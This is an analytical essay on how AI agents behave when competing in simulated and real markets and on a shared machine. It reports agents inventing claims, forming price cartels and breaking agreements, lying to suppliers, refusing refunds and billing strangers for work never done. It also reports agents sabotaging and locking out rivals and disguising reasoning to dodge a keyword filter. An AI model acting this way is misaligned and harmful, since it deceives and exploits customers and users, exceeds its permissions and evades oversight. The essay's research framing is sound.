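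The simulated audience was more realistic than one might expect. El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches, one written by Llama before it was trained with text feedback and one written after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. But they weren't buying anything. Real customers can return a watch case that isn't silicone or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize invented claims.

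The experiment shows at most that competing for approval can reward deceit, not that deceit spreads from one agent to another. During training, each model's drafts competed only against each other, so no agent lost customers to a dishonest rival or learned from one.

### Later experiments with persuasion and bargaining

Models may learn ruthless strategies without having rivals. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. Another model played a juror, and the prosecutor's reward depended on how much it raised the juror's estimated probability of conviction. Every case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence was easier to identify than in El and Zou's tasks.

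The models became much more persuasive after training. Before training, Qwen3-8B raised a skeptical juror's probability of conviction from 10% to 47%. After training, it raised it from 10% to 96%. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

False and coercive arguments were among those most strongly associated with a change in the juror's mind, but so were some honest ones, such as logical arguments. The reward did not distinguish between them. Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether claims the models had invented were true. Models with more training were more likely to say yes. Some of the inventions were therefore errors rather than lies, and the same may be true of the figures in Qwen's social media posts.

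In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller with conflicting interests bargained by exchanging messages and price offers. The seller had a lowest acceptable price and the buyer had a highest one. In some matches, one side knew both prices while the other could only guess.

Models without special training already misled each other, but doing so did not help them. On an honesty scale where 0 means outright lies and 1 means misleading but technically true, informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when the other side was uninformed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides, a seller who knew both prices got 29% of the available gain, while the uninformed buyer got 70%. Uninformed agents did well because they opened with more extreme offers and conceded less.

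Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to make as much money as possible. The model got better deals and became less honest. When they trained the buyer and the seller together, both bargained aggressively instead of settling on a fair split. The seller came out ahead, and their combined gain was lower than before training. Any deal in this game captures the whole gain, whatever the price, so the loss must come from negotiations that ended without a deal.

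GPT-5.2 judged honesty in these matches. A second model, GLM 5.2, re-rated 11,760 matches and ranked the experiments in almost the same order, so the finding doesn't depend on one judge. A bigger limitation is that El and Zou, Wei and colleagues, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues all trained the same small model, Qwen3-8B, which makes their agreement partly evidence about that model.

Agents can also become more deceptive between contests without any change to their parameters. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

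### Training against misconduct

El and Zou's prompts already included an instruction to be truthful, so an instruction alone is not enough to keep models truthful. Some companies restrict what customers can train their models to do. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

Wei and colleagues compared several remedies and got the best results by telling the model which methods of persuasion were acceptable, training it briefly on honest examples and subtracting points for misconduct. With this combination, their small Qwen models balanced persuasiveness and honesty about as well as GPT-5.5. Teaching a model to recognize invented claims did not reliably make it more honest, which suggests that the reward matters more than the ability to tell true from false.

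Other approaches change the incentives in the market. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes training agents with a score that counts their effect on the whole market, and *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes that the platform lower the reputation of dishonest sellers. Reputation penalties have the advantage of also affecting sellers whose developers never trained them to be honest.

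## Competing sellers that undercut, collude and break agreements

Sellers that compete for the same customers can fight a price war, in which each cuts its price to take customers from the others and buyers benefit. They can also collude to keep their prices high, which harms buyers.

Colluding sellers face a social dilemma of their own. Suppose three sellers each pay $10 per unit for a product, and 90 customers a day each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, provided the price is at most $16. If all three sellers charge $16, each serves 30 customers and earns $180 a day. If one cuts its price to $15.99, it serves all 90 customers and earns $539 that day, while the others earn nothing. Suppose the others respond with a price war that permanently ends everyone's profits. The price cut is still more profitable if the market lasts only one or two days, but over three days the seller would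 have earned slightly more by staying at $16.

If nobody knows which day will be the last, an agreement among *n* sellers can hold when the chance of another day is at least

1 − 1/n

This is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight. A larger group is harder to keep in an agreement because each member has a smaller share of the market to lose. If all the sellers know which day is the last, the agreement should unravel backward from that day, as cooperation does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

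A seller that undercuts its rivals after promising not to is ruthless towards them, although customers benefit.

### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Sellers can collude without communicating. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learning programs set prices against each other. The programs started with no information about the market and could not send messages. Each kept a table of estimated long-run earnings for each of 15 prices, given what both sellers had charged in the previous round. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, which it did less often over time.

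Each unit cost the sellers 1. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both sellers would have charged about 1.92. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs settled on prices in between. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, two programs typically earned between 70% and 90%. In the main setting, the figure was 85% with two programs, 64% with three and 56% with four.

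To check whether prices were high simply because the programs were bad at competing, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in the next round, and both then climbed back to the old level over several rounds. The first program usually lost more from this punishment than it had gained from the cut. Nobody had written this rule into the programs, which had learned through training to react to a defector, much as tit-for-tat does, and then to forgive it.

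Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. The increase appeared about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

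Stations without a local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the software just predicted demand better, because better predictions should have helped those stations too. It also means that the first of two neighbors to adopt the software did not increase its margin by doing so. Unless that station sold more fuel, a neighbor who copied whichever station was more profitable would have had no reason to follow. The software therefore probably spread for other reasons, such as saving managers' time, and affected prices only after it had spread.

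### Language models that agree on prices

Language models are trained on text about cartels and price wars, so they may not need thousands of rounds of practice to learn these strategies. In August 2026 Anthropic described pricing games in which three to eight agents sold the same product. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit.

The agents began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on who would cover which niches. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

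Even with no direct way to communicate, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices don't prove it. Sellers with identical costs also end up at the same price when they compete fully, because any seller that charges more than the cheapest loses sales. Prices well above the wholesale cost would be evidence of collusion, but Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were. Repeating a test used by Calvano and colleagues would also help. They forced one agent to cut its price to see whether the others would punish it and then raise their prices again.

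Because these agents began to collude almost at once, the games can't show whether collusion or betrayal spreads from one agent to another. Testing that would require a market where the sellers start out different.

### The rules of Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena, where GPT-6 Sol won three of four games, is such a market. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated.

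Andon Labs deliberately made the market unpleasant. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after making an attractive offer, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Customers may demand refunds at any time. Their purchases depend on the weather, season, day of the week and price. In the Arena, where all the machines stand in the same place, customers nearly always choose the cheapest option.

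The agents can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored only on its own balance. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site that summarized a report by RuntimeWire, the agents in the July games knew their rivals were AI systems but didn't know which models, because each agent used a human name.

An agent can complain to the management about a rival's unfair behavior. But in July, every complaint got the same automatic reply that it "may or may not be acted upon", and the management never intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). An agreement between two agents was therefore only a promise, unlike the binding contracts that made cooperation work so well in CoopEval. The agents had a year to punish a broken promise, but they knew when the year would end.

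### The cartel organizer that finished last

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes five games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished behind both.

Fable 5 was aware that it was doing something wrong. In one game it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same game, when repeated one-cent price cuts were hurting both it and a rival, Owen, it considered offering Owen an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It reasoned that, at worst, Owen would ignore the offer.

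Besides fixing prices, it wanted to become the wholesaler for one of its rivals, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", so that it could dictate that rival's prices. It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted less.

Five games are very few, so Andon Labs ran 24 more simulations with other kinds of business. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. But email volume doesn't fully explain the gap, because the share of Fable 5's emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high.

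Fable 5 may have lost because its cartels helped the seller that stayed out of them. In the example with 90 customers, if two sellers keep their promise to charge $16 and the third charges $15.99, the third gets every customer. The cartel's members sell nothing, while the outsider earns about three times what it would have earned as a member, without breaking any promise. GPT-5.5 was the outsider whenever Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had an agreement, but Andon Labs has not published the daily sales that would show how much it gained.

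Fable 5 may also have been a weaker seller. It made less money than the older Opus 4.7 when each ran a machine alone, with no rivals to collude with. Poor earnings could even have led it to collude, since a seller that is losing a price war has the most to gain from ending it. Fable 5's thoughts about Owen fit this explanation.

### Threats that hold a cartel together

Opus 4.8 willingly joined these cartels and actively enforced them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes games in which the model agreed to a rival's proposal, raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". If a drink sells for $2.00 and costs the seller $1.00, a 34% price rise increases the profit on it by 68%, as long as customers keep buying.

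When another seller cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned that it and a partner had deeper reserves and that the other seller "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". It then asked that seller to restore its prices and promised not to change its own. Calvano and colleagues' programs could only punish a price cut after it happened, but a language model can announce the punishment in advance and offer the other seller a way to avoid it.

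A threat like this is ruthless, yet it serves to keep the other sellers cooperating, at the customers' expense.

Opus 4.8 also took the risk of punishment into account. Before joining one agreement, it considered whether a rival could report it and decided that the rules did not forbid coordination. In another case it turned down an offer to collude because this was "risky and probably against the rules". The possibility of enforcement can therefore deter a model even when nobody is enforcing the rules, but this restraint won't last if agents learn that management never acts. Andon Labs contrasts it with the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model that refused to collude because "ethics and integrity matter more".

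### Eleven broken truces

In July the competitors were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This time all three broke agreements. The balances below come from TechFeed, and the numbers of broken agreements come from TechRepublic.

| | Final balance | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
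| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

Opus 5 at one point identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later proposed minimum prices anyway, along with deals to divide products among the sellers. Andon Labs says the model proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both could be true, since a model that seldom deceives people in ordinary use may still do so when it is competing against others.

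The winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also at fault. It suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to the trade publication Vending Times (2026). This trick would work if the others kept to the minimum, because they would then be the high-priced sellers in the example above.

The number of broken agreements is a rough measure of ruthlessness because the reports don't include how many agreements each model made. Eleven breaches out of 12 agreements would be very different from 11 out of 100. The count may also partly measure which model was quickest to defect, since once one seller has broken a three-way truce, the others can cut their prices without breaking any agreement.

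### Did ruthlessness pay?

The most ruthless seller did not win in either June or July. Fable 5 started all the cartels and came last, and Opus 5 broke far more agreements than its rivals and came second. But Kimi K3 broke the fewest agreements and earned less than half as much as the others, so keeping promises was not enough to succeed.

The $400 difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 could easily be luck. On Andon Labs' leaderboard for models running a machine alone, the averages have margins of ±$1,338 for GPT-5.6 Sol and ±$2,094 for Opus 5.

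Opus 5's solo average, $11,182, was the highest of any model when the July results came out, and some reports mistook it for a competition result. TechRepublic describes it as a record for "competitive vending machine operation", and Vending Times says that Opus 5 finished with the highest balance. An owner who read these reports would conclude that the agent with 11 broken agreements had beaten its rivals, and might buy it for that reason. A ruthless strategy could spread this way even though it had not won the competition.

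Refusing refunds earned Opus 5 very little. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games, and in one game it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money and had no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If Opus 5 had paid as much, it would have ended each game with about $108 less, or 1.5% of its final balance. A real seller could lose more than that through a few bad reviews.

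Lying to suppliers may be worth more. In a solo run that Andon Labs reported in September, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and its supplier refused its request for $1.00. It then falsely told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price, which was 26% lower than what Claude had been paying.

Even so, GPT-6 Astra was not the only honest model to do well. GPT-5.5, whose claims about prices were true, finished ahead of Fable 5 in the Arena. Comparing models can't show how much lying helps, because they also differ in skill. Opus 4.8, for instance, showed none of its predecessors' deceptive behavior and earned much less than Opus 4.7. But Andon Labs found that it also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept its price for Coke well above its competitors' even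 after sales had stopped. Honesty caused none of these problems. Opus 4.8 was also worse at negotiating and accepted prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7's, a difference that Opus 4.7's lies may have helped produce.

An owner comparing bank balances would still have kept Opus 4.7, even though it had formed cartels and lied about paying refunds. Selection works on the whole agent, so if a model is both good at stocking a machine and willing to cheat, rewarding its skill also spreads its willingness to cheat.

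A better test would change one thing at a time. Andon Labs could run the same model twice against the same rivals, once as it is and once with software that blocks emails containing false prices. The difference in the final balance would show how much the model earned by lying. The same method would work for broken agreements, using software that holds an agent to any price it has promised to charge.

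### Did rivals answer in kind?

Collusion spread from one agent to another in the June games when Opus 4.8 joined agreements that Fable 5 had proposed. GPT-5.5 had the same opportunity but never joined, so whether collusion spreads to an agent depends heavily on the model it runs on.

It is less clear whether betrayal spread in July. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and the other two models broke three between them, so they evidently didn't answer each breach with one of their own, or make and break promises to anything like the same extent. They may well have retaliated by cutting prices, which doesn't count as a breach once an agreement has collapsed. To find out whether betrayal spread, researchers would have to use the order of events in each game to check whether agents became more likely to cheat after a rival had cheated them.

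Each game also starts with new copies of the agents, so a seller can't carry a reputation for breaking truces from one game to the next. Andon Labs picks the Arena's competitors, often because they are new, and doesn't copy the winners, so the series of games is not an experiment in selection.

None of the three competitors in the September games colluded, which suggests that competition alone doesn't push models towards cartels. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs, although it faced much the same incentives as Opus 5. The most likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic trained the newer model differently, but Andon Labs doesn't establish the cause. One model's refusal can also protect the market from collusion by the others, since a cartel needs at least two members and works badly if any seller stays out.

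One form of ruthlessness had disappeared, but several others continued. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds, Grok 4.7 made it a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

Avoiding cartels does not seem to have made the September competitors poorer. The table compares what five models earned alone and in the Arena.

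| | Alone | In the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July, with cartels** | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| **September, without cartels** | | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

Competition took the largest share of solo earnings from Opus 5, in July, and the smallest from Opus 5.5, in September. If the July cartels had kept prices high for long, the July models should have lost less than the September ones. The competitors were different each time, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that sellers gain little from agreements that keep breaking down.

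### The instruction to make money

None of these models were instructed to lie or fix prices. In the solo version, the agent is told in its prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. According to AI Engineer (2026), which summarizes a conference talk by Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, the benchmark was not originally designed to study misconduct. Petersson says an ordinary business goal can make bad strategies attractive, just as someone who gets away with tax fraud keeps more money.

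However, the misconduct may partly be obedience to an unusually narrow instruction. The word "solely" means that nobody will mark the agent down for how it made the money, which few employers would say to a new shop manager.

The exact goal given to the agents in the Arena also matters, and sources describe it differently. TechRepublic says the mission was to make more money than the other models, while Andon Labs says only that each agent is scored individually. An agent whose only goal is to finish first may start a price war that hurts everyone, like the firm that raised its output to 60 units. In tests by Pal and colleagues, an instruction to outscore the other agent made most models defect constantly, so a similar sentence in the Arena's prompt could explain much of the ruthlessness there.

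Andon Labs could test this by adding an instruction forbidding false claims and price agreements. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI systems treat other AI systems they manage. In that benchmark, an explicit instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behavior in all the models tested. But El and Zou's results suggest that such an instruction may stop working if the agent later learns from its profits.

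### Do the models believe in their customers?

The models often realize that the market isn't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Andon Labs thinks this awareness often helps the model excuse its behavior. The models might therefore treat real customers better.

Knowing about the test can also make a model more careful. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it, including that every product has a set price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). According to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It also ordered in quantities too small for wholesale discounts and came 12th on the solo leaderboard. The benchmark may therefore make some models look more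 ruthless than they would be in a real market, and others less ruthless.

Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had concluded that nothing in a simulation matters, it should have been as willing to commit fraud as to fix prices. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy the misconduct is to detect rather than how much harm it would do. Training could produce this pattern without the model planning it, if the developer penalizes obvious fraud but overlooks vague proposals to "stabilize" a market.

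An experiment with real money suggests that simulation doesn't fully explain this behavior. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, told it to make as much money as possible, and let it run for 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam.

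Despite this ruthlessness, the seven businesses had no revenue, and the experiment cost about $2,800 in model fees and $360 in purchases. The agents weren't rival sellers, so competition didn't cause the ruthlessness. Qwen turned to fake invoices after its emails stopped getting through, which suggests that an agent with a profit target can become ruthless simply because its honest plan has failed. More agents will be in that position in a competitive market, since one seller's success often means another's failure.

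### Price crashes and fake sellers

Vending-Bench Arena has only a few sellers, and each keeps one name throughout the game. *Agent Bazaar*, published in May 2026, studies price crashes and fake sellers, two dangers of more open markets.

Prices can crash without any ruthless agent if each seller keeps slightly undercutting the lowest price it can see. In the example with a wholesale price of $10, sellers who know their costs should stop at $10. But an agent may go lower if it misjudges its costs or expects to outlast its rivals, as Opus 4.8 said it could. Customers benefit from the low prices until some sellers go bankrupt. The survivors may then find it easier to collude, because two sellers can keep an agreement more easily than eight.

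Using fake sellers is deceptive from the start. An operator who can easily open accounts can appear as several independent sellers and replace any account that gets a bad reputation. If a market has three honest sellers with one account each and one dishonest seller with nine accounts, a buyer who picks an account at random will deal with the dishonest seller three times out of four, even though only one of the four sellers is dishonest.

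Fake accounts also make it harder to measure whether ruthlessness is spreading. If the dishonest seller goes from one account to nine, the share of dishonest accounts in this market rises from 25% to 75%. No honest seller has changed its behavior or gone out of business, even though the rise looks like a successful invasion. A platform has to know who controls each account to tell a real invasion from one seller opening more accounts.

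## Agents with conflicting instructions on a shared machine

In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment with three copies of one Claude model. Unlike the models in Vending-Bench Arena, which knew from the start that they had rivals, these agents didn't know anyone else was there. Each worked on its own simulated computer, and a fourth computer held a program written in Python. One agent had to convert the program to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for each model.

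Only one agent could succeed, because each conversion would replace the others. But nobody had told the agents to compete, and there was no reward for winning.

### From interference to sabotage

At first an agent noticed only interference that it couldn't explain, such as its new version of the program stopping or disappearing. All the models quickly assumed that someone was impeding them on purpose. They protected their own work and began to attack the others', more aggressively as the fight went on. They repeatedly shut down rival programs, disabled each other's accounts, and disguised hostile code as harmless software or as the work of another agent.

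At first, the agents were wrong to think they were under attack, since the others were only following their own instructions. But agents that believed this retaliated, so all three soon faced deliberate sabotage. Noise can similarly lead two tit-for-tat players to keep retaliating against each other, but their retaliation is never worse than the original offense, whereas these agents could escalate each time.

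An agent with administrator rights on the shared machine could also prevent retaliation by cutting off its rivals' access. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a victim can always defect in the next round. The ability to lock rivals out gives an advantage to the agent that does it first.

Some agents considered force even though they did not mistake the other agents for enemies. A copy of Mythos Preview thought about revoking the others' access and called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". But it weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable for everyone.

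Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar, earlier fight that broke out by accident among a group of Mythos 5 agents solving math problems. Faulty software sometimes started them in the same folder, where they had to share files and a limit on their use of an online service. Many of them shut each other down, and some launched decoys or gave their programs misleading names to avoid being shut down. Some wrongly blamed the shutdowns on a filter that scanned their reasoning for forbidden keywords, so they began to disguise their vocabulary.

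Unlike the programmers in the experiment, these agents had no conflicting goals. All of them could have solved their problems by taking turns. Anthropic had found no other such fight in monitoring its internal traffic. The company says something it saw in real use inspired the August experiment, but it doesn't say whether it was this incident.

Agents can seriously damage each other without hostility. In another of Anthropic's August experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, about 20,500 requests per job. An agent that saw only its own requests failing could easily mistake this for an attack.

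### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. In some, one agent won by force, locking the others out. Others ended in passivity, when all the agents but one gave up. A run counted as a truce if all three agents agreed to stand down or to decide another way. The rest never reached a settlement.

About 118 of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the experiment, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

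Ruthlessness worked when a run ended by force or passivity, because the agent that kept fighting got control of the program. In runs that never settled, the agents fought for four hours and none of them got a lasting result.

Truces came about when agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. In many of these runs they left written apologies alongside their code, removed their hostile programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. "My peers have behaved with integrity," wrote one Opus 4.8 agent. "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.)

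In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic counts these outcomes as truces, so the 98% figure measures how the fights ended and gives little indication of how much sabotage came first.

The reversals suggest that these agents weren't simply determined to win. An agent that had shut out its rivals was free to finish its task, and letting them back in could only put the task at risk. It is less clear how freely the others agreed to peace, since an agent that has just lost its access may accept terms it would have refused before.

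### A contest that one side had shaped

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter by testing the program's performance in each language and keeping the winner. In one run, the Rust agent expected Rust to win and described its own proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", that is, choosing the measure to suit itself. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their tasks.

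This was much less destructive than a lockout, and the test itself may have been honest. But the Rust agent gained at the others' expense partly by hiding why it had chosen that test, which comes close to deception. Enforcing the agreement would not have helped the losers, because nobody broke it. The problem was its terms, as with the lopsided contracts in CoopEval.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the agents had no authority to make this deal. Two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, and no one had consulted them. A victory by force would also have satisfied one of the three users. The users may have cared about something other than speed. A company, for example, might choose TypeScript because its staff can maintain it. The truces in which agents stopped and asked for a human were better for the users, who could then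 settle the question themselves.

### Did the agents react to each other?

Within four hours, without any selection or training, agents went from ordinary programming to sabotage, and often then apologized. Ruthlessness can therefore spread very quickly when agents react to one another, and it can reverse just as quickly. Earlier training still matters because it shapes how a model reacts.

Anthropic's account doesn't include a comparison with a well-behaved rival. All three agents were copies of one model and ran into trouble in the same way, so some of them may have turned to sabotage because their task was blocked, regardless of what the others did. Qwen 3.8 similarly turned to fake invoices without having a rival. To separate this explanation from retaliation, researchers could replace two of the agents with scripts that overwrite the third agent's work once and then leave it alone. If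 the third agent still attacked, retaliation could not fully explain the sabotage.

The evidence that understanding ends the fighting has a similar gap. Agents that recognized the others' instructions also made peace, but models good at working out what others want may be more willing to compromise regardless. Telling half of the groups about the conflict at the start would help separate these explanations. If ignorance is the main cause of the fighting, those groups should rarely fight.

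The set-up also limits what we can conclude about other agents. Anthropic tested only its own Claude models, always in groups of identical copies. That may make truces easier, because an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others. *The Agents Called a Truce* notes that the researchers supplied both the incompatible tasks and the administrator rights, which seldom occur together in normal use. The results therefore don't show how often such fights happen.

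Two later studies looked at agents that routinely share something in their work. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents with their own tasks, deadlines and budgets had to negotiate for time on a shared computing resource. They developed norms for deciding whose turn it was. This suggests that agents with separate goals can share a machine if they know about each other and have a way to bargain.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba everyday tasks for several simulated users, such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. But part of the trouble was that agents didn't read their messages. Blocking orders until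 agents had read them fixed more failed group orders than running the task again. For shared budgets, appointing a team leader and stating the priorities clearly helped.

### Capability, alignment and coordination

Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level", but its figures on how the runs ended don't fit this very well. Mythos 5, which nearly always made peace, was the most capable model the company had trained when it came out in June. In Anthropic's tests of individual behavior, it was roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all earlier Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which failed to make peace most often. So the runs ended better with models that were both more capable and better aligned. Since capability and alignment improved together, the results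 can't show which of them helped, or whether some other change in training did.

How the fights began supports Anthropic's view much better. Every model turned to sabotage, including those that had done best in tests of individual behavior. Greater capability also made force more effective, and the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. Neither capability nor alignment prevented the fighting, though one or both may have helped end it.

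Another experiment also suggests that newer models coordinate less well than the number of truces implies. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a text adventure game together. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often clashed and they abandoned most of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 worked on the same files and had a high acceptance rate. Working on separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflict, but three agents that must all rewrite the same program can't do that.

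Future training could make such conflicts more likely. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson expects that overeager agents could clash over increasingly subtle mistakes, even when they are supposed to be cooperating. Developers can't solve this just by teaching agents to give way, because an agent that gives way too easily may abandon its user's task or join a misbehaving group. But training agents to resist exploitation may make them more stubborn about their goals.

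### Debates in which the loser is removed

The programmers in Anthropic's experiment turned on each other without any threat from the researchers. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such a threat in *The Hunger Game Debate*. They had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discuss a question over several rounds. In each round, every agent read all the earlier answers and wrote a new one. In the prompt for the competitive version, they told the agents that the discussion was a zero-sum game with a single winner, that the loser would "be removed from the platform", and that completing the task came first.

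The agents answered questions with definite answers that took a lot of searching to find, and wrote research proposals and short persuasive essays. Another language model rated each answer for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on opponents and flattery, which together make up the competitiveness score below. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Factuality is the average rating of an answer's claims when checked against web searches, from 0 for false to 1 for true.

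| Task and type of debate | Competitiveness | Accuracy or factuality | Drifted off topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search questions** | | *Accuracy* | |
| Ordinary | 0.07 | 0.24 | 14.7% |
| Threat of removal | 0.19 | 0.20 | 30.0% |
| Threat and fair judge | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0% |
| **Research proposals** | | *Factuality* | |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.28 | 25.4% |
| Threat of removal | 1.15 | 0.10 | 17.5% |
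| Threat and fair judge | 0.55 | 0.21 | 5.4% |
| **Persuasive essays** | | *Factuality* | |
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.50 | 14.7% |
| Threat of removal | 1.18 | 0.26 | 80.7% |
| Threat and fair judge | 0.71 | 0.36 | 9.1% |

Competitiveness rose in all three tasks, and by far the most where there was no correct answer. Boasting increased most, followed by inflammatory language and attacks on opponents. Factuality fell by about half in the essays and by almost two thirds in the proposals. The answers usually drifted further off topic too, but the proposals stayed closer to the topic than before.

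The fair judge was another model that commented on every answer after each round, using criteria such as correctness and clarity. It removed about two thirds of the rise in competitiveness for the proposals and about half for the essays. For the search questions it removed nearly all of the rise, but accuracy was half what it was without the judge. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches require. A biased judge, which favored certain agents whatever they wrote, mainly produced flattery.

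In response to the threat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted the most, while Claude Opus 4 was the most inflammatory. When Ma and colleagues ran the debates with ten models, Gemini was the most competitive. GPT-5 was nearly as strong overall but stayed fairly restrained, so in this experiment too, capability was a poor guide to how an agent treated its rivals.

The debaters never sabotaged anyone, but they could only write. The agents on the shared machine had much less reason to fight but did far more harm, because they had administrator rights. *The Agents Called a Truce* therefore recommends giving agents only the permissions their work requires.

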